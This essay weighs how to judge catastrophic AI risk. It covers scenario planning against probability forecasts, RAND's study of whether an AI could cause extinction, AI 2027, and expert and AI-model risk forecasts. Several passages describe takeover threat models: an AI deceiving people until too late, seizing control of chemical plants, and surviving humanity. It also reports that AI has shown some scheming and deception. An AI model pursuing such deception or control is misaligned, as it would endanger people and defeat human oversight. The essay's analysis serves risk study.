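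The method is less helpful when one future is far worse than the rest. Suppose the sea might rise so far that any of the walls would fail, at a cost of $10 billion, and that moving the whole city inland would cost $2 billion in every future. The adjustable wall then has a regret of $8 billion in the extreme future, while moving the city never has a regret above $1.9 billion. A planner who minimizes the largest regret has to move the city, even if the extreme rise has only a one in a million chance of happening. Moving the city minimizes expected cost only if that chance is at least 14%.

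The answer therefore depends on whether the planners consider the extreme future plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgment of probability. In AI policy, almost any measure that would prevent human extinction looks worthwhile if planners include that future, and a waste of money if they don't. Lempert and colleagues accept that analysts have to make subjective choices about which models, assumptions and policies to consider. They think the main advantage of using scenarios is the incentive it gives analysts. Someone who has to produce a probability may be tempted to understate the uncertainty, while someone looking for a policy's weaknesses has a reason to consider more futures.

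### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued for longer than AI researchers about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Researchers had produced them with six computer models and a wide range of assumptions about population, technology and other factors. They gave none of the scenarios a probability and maintained that it was impossible to do so. The IPCC used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100.

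The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people had to know how likely dangerous warming was before they could decide how to respond. If experts didn't provide probabilities, he warned, users would pick a scenario arbitrarily or assume that all were equally likely.

That assumption can be badly wrong. Someone who treated every temperature in the IPCC's range as equally likely would have put the chance of more than 4.9°C of warming at about 20%. The IPCC (2007) later cited a study that estimated a 90% range of 1.7°C to 4.9°C, which leaves only about a 5% chance of more warming than that. Another team's 90% range was 1.1°C to 4.5°C, so experts who assigned probabilities also disagreed, but by much less.

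Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in the same journal with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that natural scientists can repeat an experiment and count the results, but nobody can rerun the 21st century to count how often people choose coal over solar power. Other IPCC contributors added that the lead authors had unanimously agreed that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year climate forecast had enough support to pass the panel's review.

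The two sides were partly talking about different kinds of probability. The lack of repeated trials is a good reason to deny that emissions have a known frequency, but Schneider could accept that and still ask for experts' degrees of belief. His side argued, in the IPCC's summary, that policymakers would otherwise assign probabilities themselves, without experts' techniques for controlling bias. Lempert and colleagues, who included Nakicenovic, had a better reply to this than the argument about frequencies. They expected policymakers to believe whichever experts' probabilities suited their existing values, so an official distribution might not replace policymakers' own guesses.

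Later events mostly supported Schneider. In 2011 researchers published a high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, without giving it a probability. It assumed a large population, slow improvement in energy efficiency and roughly five times as much coal use by 2100. Many scientists and journalists then presented it as "business as usual", the course the world would follow without new climate policies, although its emissions were near the top of the range in studies of such futures. Its developers had added to the confusion by using the phrase themselves. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that RCP8.5 implied nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, whereas existing policies put the world on course for about 3°C.

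Defenders of RCP8.5 replied that total emissions up to 2020 had matched it closely, so it was still useful for the next few decades. This is consistent with *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios*, which compared the updated version of the scenario with probabilistic simulations from four models and found it unlikely for the second half of the century. In 2021 the IPCC also described the likelihood of such high emissions as low.

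Labeling RCP8.5 "possible but unlikely" would have prevented much of the misreading without anyone having to choose between 3% and 8%. The label would also have needed revising, because the scenario seemed more plausible in 2011, before solar power became cheap and the growth in coal use slowed.

### Could AI kill everyone if it tried?

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, used scenarios to study extinction through AI. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team doubted that probability forecasts were much use to policymakers. They assumed an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, so one convincing scenario would refute it.

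| Route | What it would require | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Killing people in every inhabited region with about 12,000 warheads | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Engineered diseases | Several pathogens that together kill almost everyone, rapid worldwide release, and a way to reach isolated communities | Can't be ruled out |
| Heating the planet | Secretly making a few hundred million tonnes of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide | A true extinction threat, but unclear how AI would bring it about |

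People are hard to wipe out because they are numerous and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Even if every nuclear warhead exploded over the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The greenhouse gases are more worrying because they last for hundreds or thousands of years and factories can already make them. The amount needed to wipe people out is less than the mass of plastic people produce every year.

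An AI could also combine these methods. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers noted that a pathogen might not need to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving population centers.

In place of a probability, the study offers four things that an AI would need on any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
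- control of important physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people until it was too late to stop it
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had died

Researchers can look for the four indicators without agreeing on a p(doom). For example, they can check whether robots can run a power station and repair a data center without human help. Vermeer notes that developers have already seen AI with some capacity for scheming and deception. If an AI had three of the indicators, people would know to keep it from getting the fourth, though the indicators don't measure the size of the risk.

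Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. This is slightly more reassuring than the study justifies. The RAND team described the greenhouse gas route as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They also examined only three routes, and failing to find a way to kill everyone by one of them is little evidence about methods they didn't consider.

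The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such dangers, made this criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It also argued that RAND had chosen the wrong starting point, because conquerors seldom need to kill a whole population. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

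This is a serious objection, because an AI in control would no longer have to hide a chemical program from inspectors. But the example of Rotterdam shows only that people surrender to an occupying army, and the group doesn't explain how an AI would gain that kind of power. When a reader of the article asked for a concrete strategy that RAND had missed, the reply listed things an AI could order people to do once it had control, such as building weapons or killing one another. It didn't explain how the AI would gain control, which is the hardest step.

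Vermeer draws one policy conclusion that his scenarios don't support. He rejects stopping AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is "highly uncertain". But whether those benefits justify the risk depends on how large the risk is, which the study deliberately didn't estimate. His other recommendations don't need such an estimate, because having fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring of new diseases would make people safer whether the threat came from AI, a government or nature.

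### Who intends it, and in what order things happen

The RAND researchers found extinction implausible by the three routes they examined unless someone was trying to cause it. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a future in which nobody is trying to cause extinction. Robots gain legal rights, do most of the work and come to outnumber human consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve.

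Critch and Tsimerman wrote stories to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask, "But how?" They sort every event in which AI plays a part in killing almost everyone by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or AI itself. In the story about states, countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines, and each attack sets off a larger one. In the one about institutions, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a disease after vaccinating its staff.

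Critch and Tsimerman's five categories cover every possible case by definition, but their stories cover only some. For example, a treaty against automatic retaliation would prevent the drone war they describe but leave many other ways for states to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman exclude extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody would be killed.

Their categories are most useful when combined with RAND's routes. Requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA makes an engineered disease harder to produce, whoever wants one. Training AI not to want to harm people protects against harm that AI itself intends, but a state or a terrorist could still misuse a system that obeyed them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly traces six kinds of catastrophe from a hazard (such as a model that can help make weapons)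 through an event (someone releases a weapon) to the resulting deaths. Like the trees in the Reactor Safety Study, Chin's maps show where a safeguard could interrupt the sequence, but they don't include failure rates.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tells one story almost month by month, whereas the UK and OECD scenarios are sets of contrasting futures. Critch and Tsimerman describe it as an attempt at a detailed prediction. The story splits into two endings at a decision near the end of 2027. In one ending, a company races ahead with AI it can't control, which later kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

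Such detail lets readers check the story as the dates pass and find the step they disagree with, but it also makes the whole story very unlikely. If it contained 20 developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all 20 would be about 1%. Critics and supporters therefore prove little by pointing to a single wrong or right detail. Readers can learn more by asking which developments the ending depends on. If AI took over most AI research in 2029 instead of 2027, the warning would still apply, but if that never happened, the story would lose its main mechanism.

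### Vivid stories seem more likely than they are

Each detail added to a story makes it less probable but often easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations.

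An invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters mistook a better explanation for a higher probability, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. A reader of *AI 2027* could make the same mistake by judging its path to extinction more likely than the bare claim that AI might kill everyone.

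Planners usually write several contrasting scenarios, but Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, found that this didn't make the exaggerations cancel out. In experiments he described in 2005, experts on Canada and Japan imagined in detail how various futures for those countries might come about, such as Quebec leaving Canada. Afterward, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 1. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters. They raised their estimates for almost all the futures because they could see how each might happen.

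Suppose an expert gives four futures probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. After working through a story for each, she gives them 50%, 40%, 35% and 25%, which add up to 150%. Dividing each number by 1.5 would bring the total to 100%, but it wouldn't restore her original views. The least likely future would rise from 10% to 17%, and the most likely would fall from 50% to 33%.

By contrast, people underestimate possibilities that nobody has described to them. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a list of reasons why a car might not start, with a final category for all other problems, which people put at about 8%. When the researchers removed several of the main causes from the list, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but people who saw the shorter list put it at only 14%. Policymakers who read only RAND's three routes could similarly underestimate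 the danger from everything else.

Scenarios can correct an estimate that was too low because people hadn't thought of something, but they can also inflate one that was already reasonable. If someone reads a detailed scenario and their p(doom) rises from 1% to 5%, the change alone doesn't show which has happened. It helps to ask whether the scenario contained a fact or mechanism that was new to the reader, or only made a familiar one easier to picture.

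### Preparing without predicting

Scenario planners often reply that scenarios are meant to help people prepare, so it doesn't matter if people misjudge how likely the scenarios are. The Government Office for Science calls its scenarios tools for exploring the future, not predictions, and treats estimates of their likelihood as outside its scope. This is a good answer when the aim is to find a plan's weak points. The department with the retraining plan can discover that it needs a second plan without knowing how likely the "Transformation Economy" scenario is.

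Scenarios work less well when preparation is expensive. A government with $1 billion to spend on preparing for two possible futures has to divide the money, and if it spends half on each, it is acting as if they deserve equal weight. Officials will often set the budget just after reading the scenarios, when Tetlock's results suggest their sense of what is likely will be least reliable.

Signposts involve probabilities too, because an event is a useful signpost only if it is more likely in one future than in another. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2028 if the world is heading for "Take-Off", and a 30% chance if it is heading for "Augmented Growth". Seeing this happen should triple the odds of "Take-Off" relative to "Augmented Growth". Planners who choose this signpost are judging a likelihood ratio, even if they never write it down. If they leave out the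 prior probability of each future, they can't tell whether "Take-Off" is now likely or only less unlikely than before.

Supporters of scenarios usually cite Shell as evidence that they help people prepare. Shell's planners described a sudden rise in oil prices shortly before the crisis of 1973, which is said to have helped the company respond faster than its rivals. But this is one famous success, and companies rarely publicize scenarios that didn't help.

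The British government's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger, which is the worst version that officials consider plausible after excluding very unlikely ones. Officials rate the scenario's impact and place its probability in one of five bands, so the method still uses probabilities. In the 2023 edition, the lowest band was anything below 0.2%, which includes both a 1 in 1,000 risk and a 1 in 1,000,000 risk.

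A severe pandemic had been near the top of the UK government's list of risks for more than a decade when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, so officials had not underrated the danger. But their worst case was an influenza pandemic. They had assumed that a new virus would inevitably spread through the population, and had planned mainly to cope with the sick and the dead. The public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk. If officials had also considered a virus that spread more slowly than influenza, they would have had a reason to prepare for large-scale testing and contact tracing, which the country had to improvise in 2020.

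## Do methods that combine scenarios, tests and probabilities work better?

Officials who plan with scenarios still have to decide how much to spend on each one, which is hard without knowing which is most likely. Forecasters can supply probabilities, but they do best on narrow questions about the next year or two. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, an essay first published in October 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed combining the two methods. Planners would write scenarios for the distant future and derive a cluster of short-range questions from each. Forecasters would answer the questions, and planners would use the answers to judge which scenarios were becoming more likely.

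### Questions that tell scenarios apart

Scoblic and Tetlock's example was four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". For the triumphant future, they suggested asking whether China would control a particular Taiwanese-held island by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. The questions cover different subjects so that one misleading event can't sway the result. They must also be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer them without asking what they meant. This makes it harder for someone who has vividly imagined a scenario to see signs of it everywhere.

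A forecast can shift the weights before the event itself happens. Take the earlier signpost of AI doing most AI research by 2028, which had a 90% chance if the world was heading for the UK government's "Take-Off" scenario and a 30% chance if it was heading for "Augmented Growth". If those are the only two possibilities and are equally likely, the signpost has a 60% chance overall. Seeing it happen would raise the probability of "Take-Off" to 75%, and seeing it fail would lower it to 12.5%. Now suppose new evidence leads forecasters to raise the signpost's probability from 60% to 70%. The probability of "Take-Off" becomes

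0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 12.5% ≈ 56%

so planners can begin adjusting two years early. (The calculation assumes that the new evidence bears on the scenarios only through this question.)

A policy research center at Georgetown University tried a simpler version of the method in a project called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) described three scenarios for 2025 that differed in how tense US-China relations were and how well the AI industry was doing. They broke each scenario into trends that would precede it, found statistics for each trend, and asked a crowd of mostly graduate students to forecast those statistics.

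Page and colleagues looked for departures from past trends. For example, the crowd expected $505 billion of US-China trade in 2021, which was $142 billion below the level projected from historical data. Dividing that gap by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval, $156 billion, gave a departure of 0.9. Three other signs of tension scored 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight would have raised the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues could have calculated a score for each scenario, but decided that this would magnify the errors from choosing and weighting the statistics.

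Their caution was justified, because trade turned out to be a poor sign of US-China tensions. The crowd was right that tensions would rise, but trade between the two countries in 2021 came to about $655 billion, close to the historical projection of $647 billion.

A precise question can also exclude an event closely related to its subject. In a survey that ended on June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave this a 50% chance. Two days after the survey ended, the US government ordered a halt to foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, so a planner using this question as a signpost of government intervention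 would have had to record no intervention.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

The same LEAP survey, the panel's ninth, combined scenarios with probabilities by asking experts for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers under each scenario and with neither assumed.

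| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Neither assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The Institute summarized this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall risk by 2050 would be

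(chance of rapid progress × 5%) + (chance of slow progress × 1%)

Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance gets 1.4%, and someone who gives it a 90% chance gets 4.6%, even if they agree completely about how dangerous each kind of progress would be.

We can also work backward from the last column to the weight the experts seem to give rapid progress. This weight is the chance of rapid progress by 2030, so it should be the same in every row. The figures for 2030 and 2050 imply about 24% and 25%, but those for 2100 imply 37.5%.

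The mismatch can arise even if every expert is consistent, because medians don't combine like one person's probabilities. Suppose three experts all give rapid progress a 50% chance. The first puts the risk at 0.2% with slow progress and 20% with rapid progress, the second at 1% and 2%, and the third at 5% in both cases. The medians are 1% and 5%, which combine to 3%. But the experts' overall estimates are 10.1%, 1.5% and 5%, so their median is 5%. LEAP has also used a "moderate" scenario between the other two, which the two-scenario calculation ignores.

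The 23% for rapid progress from an earlier wave of LEAP can't be used as the missing weight, because panelists were predicting the panel's own later opinion. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* explains why this isn't a probability. A panelist who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who is 99% sure. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

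Another objection in the critique was that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress, including AI that could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. That objection now looks weak, because AI in the slow scenario still rarely finds original solutions to difficult problems at the end of 2030, but AI actually solved a major open mathematics problem in 2026. The scenario may still be right about household robots, but the mathematics result is a reason to give it less weight. If the weight on rapid progress rose from 25% to 50%, the risk implied by the medians for 2050 would rise from 2% to 3%, even if nobody had learned anything about whether powerful AI is safe.

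A test might help people agree on the weight. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI would advance as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. Progress was measured in effective compute, which counts both increases in computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

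The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. That result would remove most of the disagreement, almost entirely by raising the superforecasters' estimates. A high score on a set of day-long research tasks would have made little difference, because many participants already expected AI to achieve it by 2027.

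The groups remained far apart on how faster progress would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling in a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence. The superforecasters were divided on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. With only 18 participants, the exact numbers are uncertain, but the result resembles that of the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The two sides can agree more easily on a test of how fast AI is improving than on what that improvement will lead to.

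### A weekly forecast by four AI models

Surveys of experts go out of date quickly when AI is changing this fast. AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters on ordinary questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has begun using them to forecast catastrophic risks too. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four AI models. At its launch in September, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

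| AI-caused catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two answers must average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Opus 5's answer was therefore at least 3 percentage points lower than the other three, which were fairly close together.

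A range of 1.5% to 7.5% is narrow for this subject. In the 2022 tournament, even the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction spanned a factor of 48. But the models' agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The models come from only two companies, which train them on much of the same text, and they can find the same published estimates online. Some of what they find will be wrong. For example, the Institute wrote in its launch post that Amodei put the chance of human extinction "within the next few decades" at 25%, although he had mentioned neither extinction nor a date.

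AIRO also measures how the forecast risk depends on AI's abilities. Each model first forecasts the highest score any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming that the top score equals its own 75th-percentile forecast, which it gives AI a 25% chance of exceeding. This assumption raised the models' risk forecasts for 2030 by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

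The effect is much smaller than the twelvefold difference between LEAP's two scenarios, but the two results don't conflict. Six months of strong AI progress would be only a small step toward the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses the best people at nearly everything by 2030.

No one will be able to check AIRO's main forecasts soon. A year without a catastrophe is almost certain whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%, so it would provide little evidence for AIRO's forecasts over forecasts a hundred times higher.

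### From small harms to large ones

Forecasts of smaller harms are easier to check because those harms happen more often. AIRO forecasts several kinds, including epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages, so an event could reach it through damages alone.

The LEAP panel expects to see smaller harms fairly soon. Its median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, and its median expert gave 62%. If such an event happens, both groups saw a one in four chance that it will come by 2031. Cybercrime forecasts can be checked every year against losses reported to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected these losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress or $70 billion with rapid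 progress.

If forecasters do badly on these questions, people will have a reason to doubt their estimates for larger catastrophes. Doing well is less informative, because the larger catastrophes may have different causes. Experts mostly expected the smaller events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into power grids and other critical systems. Someone could predict those events accurately without knowing anything about whether a highly capable AI would try to take control.

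Judging by their estimates, the experts don't seem to think of a catastrophe as a larger version of these accidents. A 62% chance of at least one event killing 50 people corresponds to about one such event on average by 2050. A catastrophe that kills 800 million people is 16 million times as deadly. Researchers since Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the statistics of war, have found that wars ten times as deadly are roughly a third as frequent. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 would be about 1 in 3,000. The experts put it at 2%, about 60 times higher. The comparison is rough, since an event could also count towards the 62% because of its cost rather than its deaths. Still, the experts must expect AI's worst disasters to be much more common, relative to its small ones, than the worst wars are relative to small wars, and we can't tell whether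 they are right by counting small accidents.

Small disasters may also prevent large ones. In their explanations, LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether early disasters would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If early disasters do lead to protections, a disaster in 2029 would be evidence that AI is dangerous but also a reason to expect less danger afterward. A forecaster has to estimate both effects, and the number of small disasters helps only with the first.

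### Estimating a scenario one step at a time

Another approach is to turn a scenario into steps, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors, and ask experts for the numbers that no record supplies. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 ransomware attacks a year, locking up victims' data and demanding payment. One attack in ten succeeds, 30% of the victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The criminals' yearly income is

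50 × 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 × $550,000 = $16.5 million

If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 15%, the total triples to $49.5 million. Readers can see in the model where AI adds to the danger and can change any single estimate they disagree with.

Researchers can connect probability estimates to test results. Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) showed cybersecurity experts a hacking exercise and asked them to assume it was the hardest one an AI could solve. The experts estimated how likely an attacker with that AI would be to develop working malware, if the attacker's chance without it was 25%. The researchers did this for five exercises of increasing difficulty, which let them convert a benchmark result into a probability.

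Such studies are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with language models. They had one model play five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. The simulated specialists went through the rounds of a Delphi panel, and another copy of the model summarized their answers.

Nobody can observe the success rate of attacks that haven't happened, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for conditions that a reliable panel would have to meet. The panel should be accurate on similar, measurable quantities, and its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence. They also compared its estimates with those of human experts and read its reasons to see whether they addressed the actual problem.

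For the measurable quantities, the researchers used AI systems' success rates on three sets of hacking tasks. They gave the panel all the results but one and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels using two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The panels lost most of this accuracy when the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and tasks.

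This is good evidence that the panels use information sensibly, but most of the improvement came from learning the AI systems' names. A panel can do well by knowing which AI systems are strong, without knowing how criminals will behave. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a human study of ransomware, the panels were close to the experts' median on probabilities but diverged from it on the number of attackers and how often each would try. A capability threshold leaves out both of these quantities, and they can change the total risk by a factor of 100.

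Agreement with human experts is also an uncertain standard, since the experts disagree with one another. In Murray's study, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of them by only 5. The AI panels did worse on distant events. Both estimated that melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by about 65 millimeters by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120. Their estimates for 2300 differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

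The strongest argument for these panels is that researchers can find a mistake and run them again. At first, the panels gave surprisingly low figures for ransom payments. Their reasoning showed that most of the specialists had multiplied the average payment by the 30% of victims who pay, although the question was only about victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Correcting a human panel would have meant reconvening it, and the experts would have remembered their earlier answers.

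However, agreement within a panel is a poor guide to how certain the panel should be. Discussion reduced the average difference between specialists played by the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5. But it left most of the error that came from the choice of model, since the same specialist played by two different models differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 afterward.

Estimates about ransomware are also unusually easy to check, because victims and payments can be counted. An AI panel could produce probabilities for Carlsmith's chain of steps just as quickly, but few measurable quantities are similar enough to those steps to test whether the panel's estimates are better than guesses.

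### What a condition causes

LEAP's scenarios, AIRO's capability scores and the tests in METR's survey all rely on conditional forecasts, which describe worlds where some condition holds. Governments usually need to know what would happen if they *made* the condition hold, which can be very different. In Alexander's example, voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already doing badly, so a bad economy after a Democratic victory doesn't show that the Democrats caused it.

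The error could make a good AI policy look harmful. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being hard to control, and a safety law would halve the risk of catastrophe either way. Governments are 80% likely to pass the law if AI is hard to control, because frightening incidents push them to act, and 20% likely otherwise.

| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if AI is hard to control | 10% | 20% |
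| Risk if AI is easy to control | 1% | 2% |
| Conditional forecast | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Risk if a coin toss decides whether the law passes | 5.5% | 11% |

A perfect forecaster would report a higher risk in worlds with the law than in worlds without it, because governments mostly pass it in the dangerous ones. A politician who thought the law caused the higher risk would vote against it, even though it halves the risk.

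The same problem affects the LEAP estimates. The estimated risk by 2050 is 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress, but we can't conclude that a government could remove four percentage points by slowing AI down. In many of the worlds with slow progress, progress is slow because AI hit technical limits. Those worlds may be safer than one where companies could build superintelligence at any time and only a law prevents it. Faster progress probably does cause part of the difference, since both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that it would leave society less time to adapt. The Institute claims only that the scenarios "partially identify" the added risk.

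The choice of question would matter even more if forecasts triggered regulation. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving AI forecasters access to companies' code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the probability of events such as a biological disaster if a company deployed its model, and a high enough estimate would trigger regulation. Regulators could then act before a test revealed a dangerous ability. But companies are more likely to deploy models they have found to be safe. A forecaster who takes this into account will give a lower probability than one who estimates the risk if the company deployed the model regardless of its test results. The regulator would have to specify which question it wants answered.

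Forecasters can reduce the problem by adding more conditions. In the safety law example, comparing only worlds where AI is hard to control gives the right answer, a fall from 20% to 10%. Alexander suggests that AI could do this on a large scale. The combinations multiply as fast as the paths in a conditional tree, so there are soon far too many for a human panel, but an AI can still work through them easily. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. Someone must also think of the right conditions and be able to observe them. Here the crucial condition is whether AI is hard to control, which is what people disagree about.

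The Institute's planned tests with the strategy game Freeciv should show whether AI forecasters can tell conditional questions from causal ones. Suppose researchers play on from one saved game 1,000 times and find that cities with walls fall more often than cities without them, because players build walls when an enemy is near. They can then reload the game, add or remove a wall while changing nothing else, and count again how often the city falls. The first comparison gives the right answer to the conditional question, and the second gives the right answer to the causal one. An AI forecaster that can tell the questions apart should predict both results.

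The people Alexander spoke to in November 2026 still thought AI was worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, and expected it to improve gradually. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting the world, but Alexander hopes accuracy will fall similarly in both as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. That seems plausible for mistakes of reasoning, such as confusing conditional and causal questions, but less so for mistakes that come from missing a hidden cause, because a game's designers wrote down all its rules and an AI may have read them.
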